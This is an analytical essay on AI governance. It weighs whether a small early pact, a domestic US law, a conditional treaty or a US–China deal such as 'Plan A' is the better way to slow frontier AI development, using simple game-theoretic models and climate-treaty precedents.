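A simple example shows why the order could matter. Five states want 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of restraint respectively, and they change the level one unit at a time by a two-thirds vote. If all five negotiate from zero, they stop at two units because only three of them want to go further. If the three that want the most restraint start alone, they reach four units. When the other two join, three of the five members want less restraint, but they fall short of two thirds, so the level stays at four.

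The last two states have to accept two and four times as much restraint as they would like, respectively, so they will join only if they get something else in return. New EU members accept all existing EU law because they want access to the EU's market and funds. A compute pact would need to offer something similarly attractive.

World trade rules show what can happen when admission is easy. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) started with 23 members in the 1940s, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160. Many of the newcomers were former colonies that became members almost automatically at independence. Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* compares trade between pairs of countries over time and finds that both agreements did less to increase trade among their members as membership grew. The working-paper version points to consensus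 decision-making, and suggests that an agreement can lose depth as it grows even if it faced no trade-off between depth and breadth at the start.

The founders of a compute pact should make newcomers accept the full terms and make those terms hard to loosen. But a rule that makes the terms hard to loosen could also stop members from tightening the limit as algorithms improve, so any scheduled cuts should take effect unless two thirds of the members object.

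### Starting wide with modest terms

In *Modesty may pay!*, Finus and Maus argue for the opposite order. They find that if countries agree on modest targets instead of the ones that would be best for the members jointly, the agreement can attract more members and achieve more overall.

In the basic model, each signatory values the other members' benefits as much as its own. If each instead gives the others' benefits a weight of w, between 0 and 1, then each of k members restrains itself by 1 + w(k − 1) units, and the agreement is stable as long as k is no more than 1 + 2/w. Harstad gives the same limit for his version of the model. A weight of 1 gives the basic model's limit of three members, and a weight of ½ gives five.

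| Players | Total restraint, deep pact of three | Share of possible gain | Weight that lets everyone sign | Total restraint, modest pact of all | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 45% | 1/2 | 15 | 75% |
| 8 | 14 | 18% | 2/7 | 24 | 49% |
| 10 | 16 | 12% | 2/9 | 30 | 40% |

In this model, the modest pact has more members without reducing how much each one restrains itself, which the table puts at three units in either pact. It is modest only compared with the restraint that would be worthwhile for a group its size.

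However, the pact is stable only if its members keep the limit modest. Five developers that each take on three units of restraint get a payoff of 10.5 each. They would be tempted to go up to five units, which would give each of them 12.5, but then any one of them would gain by leaving. The remaining members also have to loosen the limit slightly when somebody leaves, because otherwise the leaver loses too little to be deterred. The pact therefore needs rules that stop its members from tightening the limit even when that would benefit them all, and such rules would be hard to defend if evidence of danger were growing.

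A government that can bind several developers by law has less need to settle for modest limits. With eight developers, a US law alone secures 51% of the possible gain, slightly more than a modest pact of all eight. Harstad's analysis supports this, since weakening the terms helps less when many members are committed to joining anyway. But this comparison leaves out racing. If racing were intense enough, the American developers would gain nothing from restraining themselves without the Chinese ones, and only the wide pact would be worth having.

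Founders may not have to ask every country for the same level of commitment. Harstad notes that it can be better for the keener countries to contribute more and the reluctant ones less. For instance, the United States could start with a strict limit while China agreed only to report its largest training runs.

Other writers on climate favour starting with a small group, though for different reasons. *Multilateral versus Sequential Negotiations over Climate Change* (Caparrós and Péreau, 2017) models a leading country that can negotiate with all the others at once or one at a time. In all but a few cases the talks end in full agreement, even where such an agreement would be unstable if negotiated all at once, but they may take a long time. The political scientist David Victor's *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) argues for starting with a small club whose members make offers that depend on what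 the others do. The VoxEU column recommends limiting talks to the twenty or so largest emitters, since emissions would still fall if the talks split into two or three competing treaties. Frontier AI already has fewer players than that group of emitters, so a small pact could include almost everyone who matters.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the conditional AI safety treaty, would include both the United States and China from the start. It is called conditional because a pause would depend on the level of risk, not on which countries join. Developers could keep training above a compute threshold as long as government AI safety institutes were satisfied with the risk. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause.

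The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and test models during training. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal would not exempt a joint international laboratory from the threshold, as some of the other proposals they review would.

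They don't expect governments to sign this immediately. Countries could start with domestic security audits, checks on cloud customers and mandatory incident reporting. The reports matter politically because people may support a treaty only after AI has done some visible harm.

Whether anyone slows down under this treaty depends entirely on test results. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing is immature and can't show that a model is safe. Two rival governments could therefore disagree about the same result, and each would have a reason to be lenient towards its own companies. The treaty would include the powers that matter, but it could restrict AI development a lot or very little.

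### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also begins with the two governments, but proposes a much more demanding agreement. It presents its recommended policy, Plan A, as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using it to work on safety. Other countries join later and get almost no say over the rules, but they receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

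The project estimates that the two sides could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are missing, which would be closer to 5% of the total, so the margin may be smaller than the scenario suggests.

The plan addresses two weaknesses of a simpler pact. It makes all frontier research public, so dozens of companies can catch up and no single one gains much by leaving. It also makes progress reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the chips added since it began, for example with kill switches that let each rival disable the other's chips. This would stop the response window from shrinking as chips accumulate, but each government would have to let its main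 rival disable much of its AI industry.

### Proposals that start at home

Amodei's three steps run in the other direction, starting inside his own company and ending with authoritarian governments.

AI Futures Project has moved towards favouring domestic action first. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues noted that their Plan A scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, and wrote that in reality it may be good to reverse the order. By December, the group wanted a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

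| Proposal | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies admit evaluators, then democracies coordinate | Talks with authoritarian governments |
| Lifland and colleagues | US rules that slow American developers | An international deal, the earlier the better |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | A pause | A US–China deal, or if that fails, the slowest progress that keeps the US ahead |
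| Conditional AI safety treaty | Audits and reporting in each country | A treaty that includes the US and China |
| Plan A | A US–China deal | Other countries join for shared benefits |

The plans differ less than they seem to. Most start with domestic measures, and all include efforts to bring in China. They differ on how much American developers should give up before China agrees to anything.

### The argument for signing first

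The case for an early pact rests on five premises:

1. The founders account for most of the danger.
2. The pact is stable among them.
3. It lasts long enough to matter.
4. It makes joining more attractive to those outside.
5. Waiting for a wider treaty costs more than signing early.

A small pact could be worth signing for the time it gained, even if no one else ever joined. It would achieve very little if the agreement among its founders collapsed or if it left out the most dangerous developer.

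### One defector at the frontier

Leicht doubts that a partial pact would reduce the danger much. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, he says that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer breaks away.

This objection is strong against a voluntary pact among three of five companies but much weaker against a law, which is why Leicht wants the government to write the industry's consensus into law and later extend it to other countries. But in September 2026 he thought Trump wasn't interested and Congress was unlikely to act in time.

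A law would still leave out Chinese developers. As long as they are three to eight months behind, the newest dangers appear first in American models, so the premise holds when an American pact starts. It becomes less true each month that American developers wait while Chinese developers continue.

### Restraint without trust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce, so that neither has to trust the other.

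American companies are much closer to having such brakes than the US and Chinese governments are, because the companies can share auditors and courts can punish them for false reports. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for the governments to monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to prepare, and that is only part of what a deal between them would need.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Plan A relies on an alarmed president who quickly compels the companies, reorganizes their chips, negotiates inspections and commits the country for a decade. He thinks this simplifies both American and Chinese politics. His criticism supports starting with something smaller, but it also partly applies to a domestic law, which needs a government willing to overrule some of its most valuable companies.

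### Giving away the lead

The objection most likely to stop American politicians from signing is that restraint would give China the lead. Amodei shares this worry, which is one reason he proposes slowing down rather than stopping.

Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would then have less to copy. That argument holds for a limited time. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader after about a year, and a leader that slows without halting would stay ahead longer.

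AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a domestic pact wouldn't be enough. Amodei expects a good deal from one or two years of slowdown. Both could accept an early pact as a way to gain time for negotiation, but only AI Futures Project's view implies that the pact will fall short unless the negotiation succeeds.

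*Introducing Plan A* warns that a deal that moves too slowly may collapse before it achieves its purpose, so a longer agreement isn't necessarily safer. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after it had been in operation for only about two years. An early pact that needs ten years of restraint to be useful is therefore a poor bet, while one that needs two is more reasonable.

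### Terms that repel later members

A small pact's founders will write terms that suit themselves, which could put off the countries they most need. China's foreign ministry has already dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer see this reaction partly as opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy. Singer doesn't think the position is permanent, and expects it may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

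According to *Introducing Plan A*, China might accept a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. A percentage cap would keep Chinese companies behind, while an equal cap in chip-hours would bring them closer to a tie. The founders may dislike an equal cap, but designing the pact to preserve their lead would remove China's best reason to join.

Moving first could also weaken the American bargaining position. If American developers have already slowed down, China gets part of the benefit of a tie without promising anything. The AI Futures Project thinks instead that a pause would show China that the United States is serious. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has evidence about which is larger. An expiry date would reduce the harm from guessing wrong. For example, the American limit could lapse after a year unless China had accepted a matching one.

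A strictly conditional pact completely protects its members' lead over China, because none of them has to slow down until China signs. But it gives China a veto over American safety policy, and the nuclear test ban shows how long a treaty can be delayed when specific states must ratify it. It would be better for members to accept a moderate limit now and promise a stricter one when China joins.

### A weak pact that uses up the will for a strong one

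Governments sometimes sign an easy agreement so they can stop discussing a harder one. Economists have criticized the Paris Agreement on similar grounds. Harstad quotes Jean Tirole, who called its voluntary commitments "an inadequate response to the climate change challenge". If AI causes a crisis that briefly makes strict limits possible, politicians could use the small pact as a reason not to adopt them.

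The history of modest first agreements is mixed. Within three years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved from a commitment to halve CFCs to a commitment to phase them out, so a modest agreement can lead to a stronger one. In AI, the terms of the White House accord were modest, and Amodei and OpenAI's leaders were proposing stronger measures two months later, but that is too short a time to show much.

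We can at least calculate how far an early pact could reduce the chance of a full treaty before waiting would have been better. The table shows the results, assuming that only the next five years matter, that a full treaty would take effect after three years, and that it has a 50% chance if nobody signs an early pact. The shares are rounded from the basic model, except the one for the nearly empty pact, which is invented.

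| Early pact | Share of possible gain each year | Lowest acceptable chance of a treaty, all years equal | Lowest acceptable chance, last two years count five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | 5% | 39% | 46% |
| Three American companies | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| US law that lapses after one year | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| US law that lasts five years | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A lasting US law is worth having even if it rules out a treaty. A nearly empty pact is worth signing only if it hardly affects the chance of a treaty. The pact among three companies is the hardest to judge. If AI becomes much more dangerous in the final two years, as many of its developers expect, this pact does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a treaty from 50% to below 30%.

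There is also a case for waiting. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models an excellent source of evidence, so time gained now is worth more than time gained then. By the same reasoning, a pact signed now could use up patience that its members would need later, when models would be more dangerous and more informative. But each year of waiting adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, and the parties can't be sure they will recognize the best moment to start.

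### Pausing instead of pacing

AI Futures Project's main complaint about Amodei's plan is that it doesn't go far enough. The project wants to prevent dangerously capable AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely, which it doesn't expect within a year or two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and envisages postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades.

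Besides his worry about authoritarian states, Amodei rejects a pause because AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His critics make the stronger case about the size of the delay, since they estimate that his waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain only a few months. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months instead.

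A pause need not wait for a wide treaty. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order one today with almost no preparation, by making companies use all their compute to serve customers until it could enforce a more precise limit. A pause would also be easier to verify than a cap on research. But because it is the strictest possible limit, members would have the most to gain by leaving, and developers abroad could catch up fastest. The US government would therefore need to set a deadline for deciding, based on how talks with China were going, whether to extend the pause or let development resume at a slower pace.
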